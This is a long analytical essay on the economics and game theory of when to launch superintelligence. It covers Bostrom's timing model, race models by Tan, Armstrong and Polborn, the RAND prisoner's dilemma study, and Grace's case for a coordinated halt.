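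Those health estimates may make people look too willing to gamble. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. Under his formula, people would refuse that bet, but they would accept a 40% risk of death for the same prize. Suppose a more cautious person would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining lifespan. Under the same kind of formula, that person would accept a 42% risk for the 1,400 years, or 8.5% with discounting. The answer therefore depends mostly on how people feel about large gambles with their lives, and we can't learn much about that from studies of ordinary medical choices.

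### Waiting for a safer system

Launching now or never is rarely the real choice, because safety research may reduce the danger while people wait. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting has a cost, since people keep dying of other causes. An average person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. If discounting plays no part, the best moment to launch is when the extinction probability has fallen to

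$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death before launch, $m_1$ is the risk after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger.

If the danger falls by 10% a year, the option of waiting lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 19%, even for someone who values all 1,400 years equally. At a starting risk of 50%, the first year of waiting removes five percentage points of danger, which far outweighs the chance of dying during that year. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year removes less than two points, and the chance of dying in the meantime cancels out the benefit.

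Waiting is most worthwhile when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the danger halves every year, people don't need to wait long. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little, and the threshold is 69%. Bostrom also combines waiting with 3% discounting, the diminishing value of extra years and a doubled quality of life. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is then 8.4 years and the risk at launch is about 21%.

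He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. This is why his slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years.

The old and sick should prefer an earlier launch because they are less likely to survive the wait. Bostrom's formula gives these results for people with different life expectancies, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

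| Years left without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 2 | 82% | None |

A healthy young person and a person with ten years to live could agree completely about the danger and still differ by more than a decade on when to launch. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable should also prefer to launch sooner, since they have less to lose. Wealth and age can therefore give a builder opposing incentives. A rich founder in their sixties has little use for more money but may urgently want a cure for ageing.

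Love for other people complicates this. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. Medical progress without superintelligence would favour waiting more clearly, because people could wait longer without dying first. Some forum critics thought he should have given more weight to this possibility and to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would lengthen the optimal wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

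### Objections to the surgery comparison

An obvious weakness of Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery is that a patient decides only about their own life. Haggstrom argues that a project that could kill everyone needs informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population. When a forum critic made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that one can study what would be good for people without settling who should decide.

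Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models assume. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would be baffled rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey, but many people do care about their children and about humanity continuing after they die, and a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves that out.

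Even a modest concern for future people makes the optimal wait in the timing model much longer. One forum critic rebuilt the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person would wait eight months and could expect to live about 1,120 years. The less selfish person would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008. The extra wait cuts the extinction risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, a large benefit to everyone who might come later and a small loss to people alive now.

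Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom lets *p* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a gamble with a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children.

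Bostrom replied that 97% is the level of risk up to which a launch would raise life expectancy, not an acceptable level of risk. The calculation leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. He also said that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing a technology to develop is not. He thinks the view that counts only existing people deserves some weight alongside others, but he would not argue that it is the correct one. His paper says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

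Haggstrom considers this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. Forum critics added that Bostrom makes the surgery comparison without saying that it depends on ignoring future people. They have a point about the presentation, but Bostrom's numbers are still a fairly good guide to what a selfish builder who badly wants to live longer would do, whether or not anyone else should do the same.

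The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. One critic pointed out that life-extending treatments might reach only a few thousand billionaires, which would barely change the world's average life expectancy. Then the builders could still gain centuries of life from a dangerous launch, while nearly everyone else would face the same risk of death and gain almost nothing.

### When a selfish actor launches too early

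A selfish person and humanity as a whole also differ in how long they can reasonably wait before building superintelligence. Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom cites, shows this and is also the source of the earlier warning that safety techniques can backfire. Binder assumes that a successful superintelligence would protect humanity from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and that a failed one would kill everyone. The aim in the model is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and gets a good future.

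Waiting makes the AI safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers. The best time to launch is when a further year of waiting would increase the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as it reduces the chance of surviving until then. If λ is the yearly risk from everything else and safety work reduces *p* at rate *r*, the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+r}$$

If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and the AI risk *p* falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until *p* is about 1%.

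Most actors care more about their own survival than humanity's, and their own is at greater risk. Binder gives the example of a government that fears a nuclear attack. If it puts that risk at 1% a year, its threshold (the largest risk from AI it would accept) is about 9%. For a selfish person with 40 years left, the yearly risk of death, λ, is 2.5% and the threshold is about 19%, almost the same as in Bostrom's model. Humanity's threshold is only 1% because Binder counts future people, so humanity loses nothing when one generation dies and another replaces it. Humanity can therefore wait longer than a selfish person, who loses everything by dying.

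A published safety technique can therefore also do harm by bringing a launch forward. Suppose the danger is 30% today, and a selfish builder plans to wait about four years for it to fall to 19%. If a new technique cuts today's danger to 15%, the builder launches immediately, at fifteen times the risk humanity should accept.

Whether the technique has done any harm depends on what would have happened during those four years. If governments would have used the time to agree on and enforce a strict safety standard, publishing the technique has taken away the chance of a much safer launch. If nobody would have stopped the builder, the launch would have gone ahead at a 19% risk, so the technique has made everyone safer.

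## How a rival can cancel the fear of catastrophe

Waiting until AI is safer to build protects a builder less if it has rivals, because a rival's AI may kill the builder in the meantime.

Participants in a 2025 online discussion of the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* disagreed about how much this matters. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do.) Matthew Barnett denied that AI companies face a coordination problem. He argued that an unsafe system would kill a company's own engineers and investors, so the harm would not fall only on outsiders, as it does when a factory dumps waste into a river. The main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people outside the winning company. Barnett concluded that companies move fast because they judge the risks and benefits differently from their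 critics, not because competition forces them to.

Another participant replied that a developer would die in the disaster no matter who caused it. If rivals are going to endanger everyone anyway, a cautious developer avoids only the risk it would have added to theirs. It weighs that small added risk against everything that depends on being first. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on its sales while the leader earns a 50% margin. Some founders also fear what a particular rival would do with so much power.

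Small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and whoever wins will launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Compared with surviving in second place, each thinks extinction is three times as bad as winning is good. One of them can cut a corner that raises its chance of winning to 55% but also raises its own system's chance of killing everyone to 11%. The overall risk rises by only 0.55 percentage points, because the risk is still 10% if the rival wins. The developer's chance of surviving and winning rises by almost four points, which is more than three times the added risk, so it cuts the corner.

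The rival then does the same. Their chances are even again, but the risk is now 11%, and each still benefits from cutting another corner. They stop only when the risk reaches 56%. Neither then has an advantage over the other, and both would have been far better off at 10%.

Barnett accepted that competition makes companies take more risk, but doubted that it makes AI development much faster than society should want. In the example, the effect of competition depends on how much cutting corners helps a developer win. If it raised the chance of winning only to 51%, neither developer would do it.

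### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

The finance researcher David Tan takes the argument to its limit in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His two players compete to deploy AGI. The leader is the one who deploys first, at a cost *I*. If the AI is safe, the players divide a prize *V*, with a share *S* for the follower and the rest for the leader. If it isn't, the result is shared ruin, a catastrophe that harms everyone alike, whoever causes it. Each player then loses *D*. With extinction probability *p*, the leader and the follower can expect

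$$L=(1-S)(1-p)V-pD-I$$

$$F=S(1-p)V-pD$$

A player would rather lead than follow if *L* is greater than *F*. The expected loss from the disaster, *pD*, is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)(1-p)}$$

The players deploy as soon as the prize is this large, and *D* has no effect on when that happens.

A developer with no rival would compare leading with doing nothing, which is worth zero. It would deploy only if *V* were above (*I* + *pD*)/((1 − *S*)(1 − *p*)). A social planner, who counts both players' losses, waits until *V* is above (*I* + 2*pD*)/(1 − *p*). If deployment costs 1, the extinction probability is 10% and the winner takes everything, the smallest prizes that justify deployment are:

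| Who decides | Disaster costs each player 100 | Disaster costs each player 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two racers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A developer with no rival | 12.2 | 112 |
| A planner | 23.3 | 223 |

With a prize of 1.2 and a loss of 100 in a disaster, the leader expects to lose 9.92 and the follower expects to lose 10. The leader launches to reduce its expected loss by 0.08, although both players would have lost nothing if neither had launched. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range between the racers' figure and the lone developer's figure, which widens as the disaster gets worse.

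His planner counts only the two players. If the disaster also killed eight billion bystanders with no share in the prize, a planner who counted them would require a vastly larger prize, but the racers would still deploy for a prize of 1.1.

The probability of disaster, *p*, still affects the racers' decisions. If *p* rises from 10% to 50%, the smallest prize that justifies deployment rises from 1.1 to 2. It rises only because the winner is less likely to collect the prize, not because the racers fear dying.

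Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy, fearing retaliation, doesn't strike either. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. When the winner takes everything, his formula for the nuclear case is identical to the one for a developer with no rival, because in both cases a player loses nothing by waiting. In his model, nuclear weapons and AI differ only in what he assumes will happen to a player who waits.

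### If the rival might have waited too

A player can be a follower only if somebody else deploys. Tan's comparison between leading and following therefore leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. He defends this omission by saying his model describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

His formulas make it easy to see what happens when a player is less sure. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits. When the winner takes everything, waiting then costs *qpD*, and the player should deploy if

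$$V>\frac{I+(1-q)\,pD}{1-p}$$

With the same figures as before, the smallest prizes are:

| Chance that the rival deploys | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 56.7 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 112 |

The disaster cancels out of the player's decision completely only if the rival is certain to deploy. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, a 10% chance that the rival holds back makes the prize the player needs in order to deploy eleven times as large.

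The quantity (1 − *q*)*p* is the risk that the player adds by deploying. A selfish developer fears the catastrophe in proportion to that added risk. Tan's result is a special case of the forum argument because Tan assumes that the added risk is zero.

Waiting can also reduce the danger by delaying the rival. In Tan's model, safety research lowers the risk over time, but he compares the leader and the follower at the same moment. Suppose a developer's restraint delays its rival's launch until the risk has fallen from 10% to 9%. That affects the developer's decision as much as a 10% chance that the rival never launches, because both lower the risk by one percentage point.

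A crowded race is closer to Tan's assumption. With five rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of deploying, the chance that none deploys is only 3%. For a loss of 100 from the disaster, the smallest prize that makes deploying worthwhile is 1.5, not much above the 1.1 in Tan's model.

Restraint may even make a rival more dangerous. In the 2025 discussion, Carl Shulman opposed a pause by the United States alone, because it would narrow the American lead and leave less time for caution when it matters most. He preferred an international agreement. Another participant saw three ways in which a lone pause could work out better:

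- The rival might gain such a large lead that it could afford to be careful.
- It might see less need to hurry and pause as well.
- It might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models.

Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but still expected the gap to close.

Tan also argues that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would do little to slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. People might conclude that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but *D* cancels anyway. Tan's argument holds if the warning changes only their view of *D*. But a visible accident could persuade each side that the other is frightened enough to stop, and then *D* matters again.

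### Choosing how careful to be

In Tan's model, players choose when to launch but not how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level from 0 to 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

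A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, *n* teams will settle on an extinction probability of

$$p=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or zero where the formula gives a negative number. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 50%. Halving the enmity removes it entirely, while increasing the number of teams to five raises it to 80%.

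The disaster doesn't cancel out in this model, because a team that cuts its own safety makes its own victory more dangerous. Enmity, *e*, is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. A worse disaster therefore lowers enmity and makes the race safer. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −10, then *e* is 0.18, and two teams take full precautions at μ = 1.

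But if skill hardly matters and winning depends almost entirely on cutting corners (μ = 0.1), the same two teams accept a 72.5% risk of catastrophe, even with this modest enmity.

Teams can become more reckless when they know more about capabilities. In a race between two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of catastrophe is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to move faster. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

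Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every developer has a product and that the most reckless one sets the risk for all of them. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless rival reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, even if some want to win much more than others.

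Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only careful one. A safer equilibrium can also exist, because a developer who goes beyond everyone else raises the risk for itself too. How safe it can be depends on how strongly a technical advantage decides the contest. In Polborn's numerical example, the catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good:

| Chance of beating one rival with a product 10% more powerful | Risk with two developers | Risk with five developers |
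| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 42% | 32% |

These are the lowest risks that the developers can sustain. A developer with no rival would take no risk, because it would win anyway.

Adding competitors reduces the risk in Polborn's model but raises it in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In the Armstrong model, only the winner's safety matters, so a team with many rivals is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. In Polborn's, developers suffer from their own carelessness whether or not they win, and a small advantage is less likely to bring victory when there are many rivals. Polborn's assumption fits a world where several companies release powerful systems at about the same time, while Armstrong's fits a race in which the first system determines the outcome.

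Polborn begins with a real case from 1942, when physicists in the American and German nuclear projects worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of this. By one account, he later decided to go ahead only if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

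Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the probability so precisely. But Compton's limit makes sense only if the fear of catastrophe still mattered to his decision. If he had been certain that Germany would explode a bomb anyway, the risk to the atmosphere would have given him no reason to stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dasdan's structural tragedy has this form. In a coordination game, each player does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. An agreement to stop is much easier to keep in a coordination game, because nobody gains by breaking it alone.

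*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows how one game can turn into the other. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of coming first is only *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *K* because of the additional danger.

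The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>K$$

and in a coordination game if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before the danger is taken into account.

For example, let first place be worth 10, second place 2, and *x* 25%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2. If the cost of the danger is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma (the first number in each cell is country 1's payoff):

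| | Country 2 goes slowly | Country 2 accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 goes slowly | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gets 7 instead of 6 by accelerating if country 2 goes slowly, and 5 instead of 3 if country 2 accelerates. Raising the cost of the danger to 3 changes the game:

| | Country 2 goes slowly | Country 2 accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 goes slowly | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
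| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Accelerating alone now brings 5 instead of 6, so if both countries are going slowly, neither has a reason to accelerate. If both are accelerating, neither has a reason to slow down, since doing so alone would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1.

In the right-hand column of both tables, country 2 accelerates. Country 1 then suffers the harm from the danger whatever it does, so the harm cancels out of its choice, and accelerating gains it 2 whether the harm is 1 or 3. Tan's model covers only this column, while the RAND model also includes the left-hand column, where the danger still deters. In both models, accelerating is the best response to a rival who is certain to race.

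A country can't be certain that its rival will go slowly. In the RAND model, it should go slowly itself if its confidence that the rival will do the same is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*K*, where *K* reflects how dangerous the race is. The country therefore needs less confidence when the race is more dangerous. It needs at least 67% when *K* is 3, but only 10% when *K* is 20.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again and again until one of them develops AGI. Countries can then show restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other accelerates once. But the threat weakens as AGI gets closer. In the game where the danger subtracts 1 from a country's payoff, suppose each round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both go slowly, 0.8 if both accelerate, and 1.2 to a country that accelerates alone. The threat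 works only while the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is below 50%. Above that, a country that cheats is too likely to win before the other can punish it.

Threats and promises both require each country to see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

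### The case for a selfish halt

Katja Grace has argued for years that racing may be a mistake even for people who care only about themselves. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a side with more weapons than its opponent takes everything the opponent owns, which is worth 10. Each side should build regardless of what the other does.

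Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything on both sides. If that chance is 50%, one player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is now to do whatever the rival does. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives three ranges. Below 45% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, between 45% and 90% it is a coordination game, and above 90% neither side should build, even if the other does.

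Grace says that her numbers are invented and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If the loss from extinction is set at 90 instead of 10, the coordination game begins at 9% instead of 45%. The upper limit stays at 90%, because a player whose rival is certain to build faces the same danger either way. A worse catastrophe therefore gives both sides more reason to stop together without giving either a reason to stop alone.

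*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar model to answer two arguments against a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because a country could too easily break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence already amounts to "firing" it. The losing side could not retaliate, so in his view deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%.

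In the essay's model, the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game when the chance of doom, *p*, reaches *b*/(*b* + *c*), the highest chance that a builder with no rivals would accept. A developer whose rival is certain to hold back is in effect alone, so it should hold back too if *p* is above that threshold.

If extinction is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash said. It falls to 10% if extinction is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay treats nine as a conservative figure and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

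How much a country would suffer by losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, so the essay concludes that Ash's fear of losing can't turn a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but the fear raises the amount of trust each side needs. Suppose extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and *p* is 20%. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer should hold back when it is more than 44% confident that its rival will do so. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation may therefore keep racing even though it would gladly stop if it trusted the other side.

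The model also assumes that a second developer adds no danger, because the first superintelligence would stop or defeat any later one. At the opposite extreme, each launch would carry its own independent risk of killing everyone. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer should then hold back *whatever its rival does* when *p* is above about 11%. The game remains a coordination game only when *p* is between 10% and 11%. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author agrees that racing can stop being an equilibrium at high risks if the loser's AI can also cause doom. Reality probably lies between these extremes, so whether a late launch would still be dangerous matters as much as the size of *p*.

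A developer can also respond to a racing rival by working on safety. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, an unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival puts everything into speed, but half of the developer's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. The developer does best by putting everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of winning from 50% to zero, because getting the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than its lost chance of winning. The example shows that racing can be the wrong response even to a rival who will never stop, though the result depends on the rival being able and willing to use the safety research.

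In a 2023 article for *Time*, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, thinking that Bob might do so anyway and would be less careful. Grace added that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people. It matters much more to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune, so they may find a race worthwhile even when most people would not.

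### What racing reveals about incentives

AI companies and governments behave as if they were in a race. Tan considers the acceleration in the United States and China during 2024 and 2025, while experts warned of extinction, to be consistent with his model. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects to this kind of inference, because people can race even when their incentives don't reward it. She compares the situation to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, and argues that the other cities' haste doesn't make it wise to bring in a horse that may contain either treasure or soldiers.

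Her objection is sound, because the same behaviour fits several explanations. Developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a coordination game where each expects the others to race. They may think the danger is small, as Barnett suggested, or they may be making a mistake. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know what developers believe and want, because how fast they go fits all of them.

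| What the developers believe | The game | What each should do if selfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* is low, and second place is still fairly good | Both prefer a race to a halt | Build |
| *p* is below the acceptance threshold, and losing is very bad | Prisoner's dilemma | Build, although both would prefer a halt |
| *p* is above the threshold, and a second launch adds no danger | Coordination game | Hold back if the rival probably will |
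| *p* is well above the threshold, and every launch adds danger | No race | Hold back whatever the rival does |

In the first row, the loser of the race ends up no worse off than before. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, both developers prefer a race to a halt as long as *p* is below about 5%, so they would turn down a treaty even if they trusted each other completely.

Hopes of a longer life greatly extend that range, because the loser of the race might live longer too. Suppose a safe superintelligence would benefit both developers as much as extinction would harm them. They would then prefer a race to no race at any extinction risk below 50%, even if they expected to lose as much by finishing second as they would gain by finishing first. Verification and trust would not stop such developers, because each wants somebody to build the AI.

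## Whether an organisation of people who want to live would refuse

The models of racing treat each company or country as a single player. A real AI developer consists of hundreds or thousands of people, and nearly all of them want to live. The sceptic in the 2015 exchange therefore expected a large organisation to refuse a gamble that a lone egoist might take. The engineers, investors and suppliers needed to build a leading AI system would all die in the same disaster, along with their families.

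The objection doesn't require anyone to care about strangers. People who think a reckless founder's project might kill their children can also obstruct it by refusing to work on it, withdrawing their money or going to the press.

In a 2025 comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Matthew Barnett made a broader version of the objection, arguing that developers share both the danger and the benefits with everyone else. He added that the leading companies hold billions of dollars in shares that a catastrophe would make worthless, and concluded that each company's private calculation "already contains a big slice of the social calculus". If he is right, even selfish builders have roughly the incentives that society would want.

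### What the lives add up to

If each of a company's 1,000 staff values their own life and the lives of three close relatives at $10 million each, extinction would cost the staff $40 billion.

That is a lot compared with their pay. An employee who expects to gain $500,000 from the project, and has four lives at stake, should accept a risk of at most 1.2%. This is also society's threshold in the earlier example, where success was worth $1 quadrillion to the world. So the sceptic's instinct is about right for ordinary employees.

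According to *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, AI companies see trillions of dollars in potential value. If success is worth $1 trillion to this company, the $40 billion value of the lives is only 4% of that, and the company's acceptance threshold, *b*/(*b* + *c*), is 96%.

The $40 billion is also only about one two-millionth of the $82 quadrillion that extinction would cost everyone now alive, while the company's $1 trillion gain is a thousandth of the total gain of $1 quadrillion. The company's share of the gain is therefore about 2,000 times its share of the loss. This is a problem for Barnett's argument, which could still hold if the two shares were equal.

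Counting the shares that a catastrophe would wipe out does little to close this gap. The value people put on their own lives already includes what their money would have bought, so adding the value of the shares counts part of the loss twice.

### Adding lives without adding gains

A more basic problem with the sceptic's sum is that it adds up every member's loss but not every member's gain, which makes a large organisation look more cautious than a small one. If 1,000 people each stand to gain *b* and lose *c*, the organisation as a whole stands to gain 1,000*b* or lose 1,000*c*, so its threshold is the same as each member's. Population size dropped out of Jones's model for the same reason.

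Size does matter if the prize is fixed, because a larger organisation has to divide it among more people. Suppose the members are equal partners who share $1 trillion, and each has four lives at stake:

| Partners | Gain per partner | Loss per partner | Acceptance threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $40 million | 96% |
| 25,000 | $40 million | $40 million | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | $1 million | $40 million | 2.4% |

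A partnership of a million people would be nearly as careful as society. This version of the sceptic's argument is stronger than the original, but it applies only to an organisation that shares its profits equally and lets everyone vote, and few companies do either.

When shares are unequal, the members' combined expected gain can be positive even if nearly all of them oppose the gamble. Suppose ten founders and directors would each gain $10 billion, and the other 990 staff would each gain $500,000. At a 2% extinction risk, each ordinary employee expects to lose $800,000 and gain $490,000, so 99% of the company would vote no. But the ten at the top expect to gain about $98 billion between them, far more than the other 990's combined expected net loss of about $300 million.

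The diminishing value of money supports the sceptic's case more than the head count does. No amount of money would lead a sensible person to accept a 96% risk of death. In Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing only from 6 units a year to 7. If this person values three relatives as much as themselves, and the relatives stay at 6 units each, the total rises from 24 to 25. The person should then accept a risk of at most 4%, compared with 14% for someone with no family.

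If the relatives would also become rich, the total rises from 24 to 28 and the limit goes back to 14%. Loving one's family therefore makes a person more cautious only to the extent that the family wouldn't share in the gains, and most founders' families would share in them.

Barnett also doubted that most AI executives want to control the world. He described Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as conventional chief executives who want market share, profits and higher margins. This helps his case more than he made explicit, because money alone gives people who are already very rich little reason to risk their lives. If he is right about their motives and they believe in the danger, such executives should be among the most cautious people in the industry.

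*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, makes a related case about countries as well as companies. It argues that people who think racing serves the major developers' own interests underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. That is a claim about what would be wise, but the sceptic made a prediction, which fails if the people in charge make the mistakes the paper describes.

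### Few of the members decide

In 2015, one respondent asked how many people in a company of a million employees have a say in when the AI is launched. Usually only the chief executive, the board and a few senior managers do. The other employees' fears affect the decision only if those few people share them or depend on the employees' cooperation.

The people at the top of such an organisation are mortal too, and they have families. But they get much more of the profit, fame and power than other members do, and the earlier calculations suggest that fame and power can justify larger risks than money can. The average member's wishes are therefore a poor guide to what the organisation will do.

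A shareholder with $10,000 of a company's shares might double their money if a dangerous project succeeds. If they value their own life at $10 million, a gain of $10,000 justifies only about a 0.1% risk of death. Millions of small shareholders therefore have strong selfish reasons to stop a project with a 1% risk of extinction. But most of them own their shares through pension funds and never hear about the decision.

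Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can launch a product with a 50% chance of making it worth $250 billion and a 50% chance of making it worth nothing. The launch raises the company's expected value to $125 billion. Directors who look only at the share price will approve it, whether the company would become worthless through an ordinary bankruptcy or through the death of everyone on Earth.

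This reply is weaker than it looks, because limited liability protects nobody from dying. Unlimited liability wouldn't deter anyone from causing extinction either, since no court would be left to award damages. Limited liability matters more for disasters that leave survivors. If an accident causes $10 trillion of harm, a company worth $100 billion can pay for only 1% of it. The company therefore has less reason to learn how to prevent such accidents, and some of the same precautions might also prevent extinction.

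### Staff can leave, but the project goes on

An employee who thinks the project is too dangerous can resign. For a selfish employee, resigning makes sense only if

$$s\,p\,c>w$$

where *s* is the chance that resigning stops the project, *p* is the extinction probability, *c* is the employee's private cost of extinction and *w* is what the job is worth compared with the next best one. With $40 million at stake and a 10% extinction risk, a person whose resignation would certainly stop the project should give up as much as $4 million to do it. If resigning has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the project, it is worth only $4,000.

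Every member of staff might make this calculation and stay, although all of them would prefer the project to end. People in a large organisation still want to live, but that desire has little influence on what each of them does. In late 1944, when it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the project continued without him.

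Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they doubt that their own choice matters. They asked 124 people, mostly students, to choose between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Anyone who took the money agreed to let the experimenters gas the mouse, and everyone had watched a video of the process. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who chose the money received €10, and all eight mice died if even one person chose it. Nobody could see the others' choices.

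Among people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and every mouse died. Group members who thought their choice was unlikely to be decisive were much more willing to take the money. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

The result for individuals is statistically fairly weak, but a second experiment supports it. People chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3% did. When the experimenters unexpectedly repeated the choice, the figure for groups rose to 70.8%, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed. Participants had greatly overestimated the chance that their own choice would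 decide the outcome, and many became more selfish as they learned how small it was.

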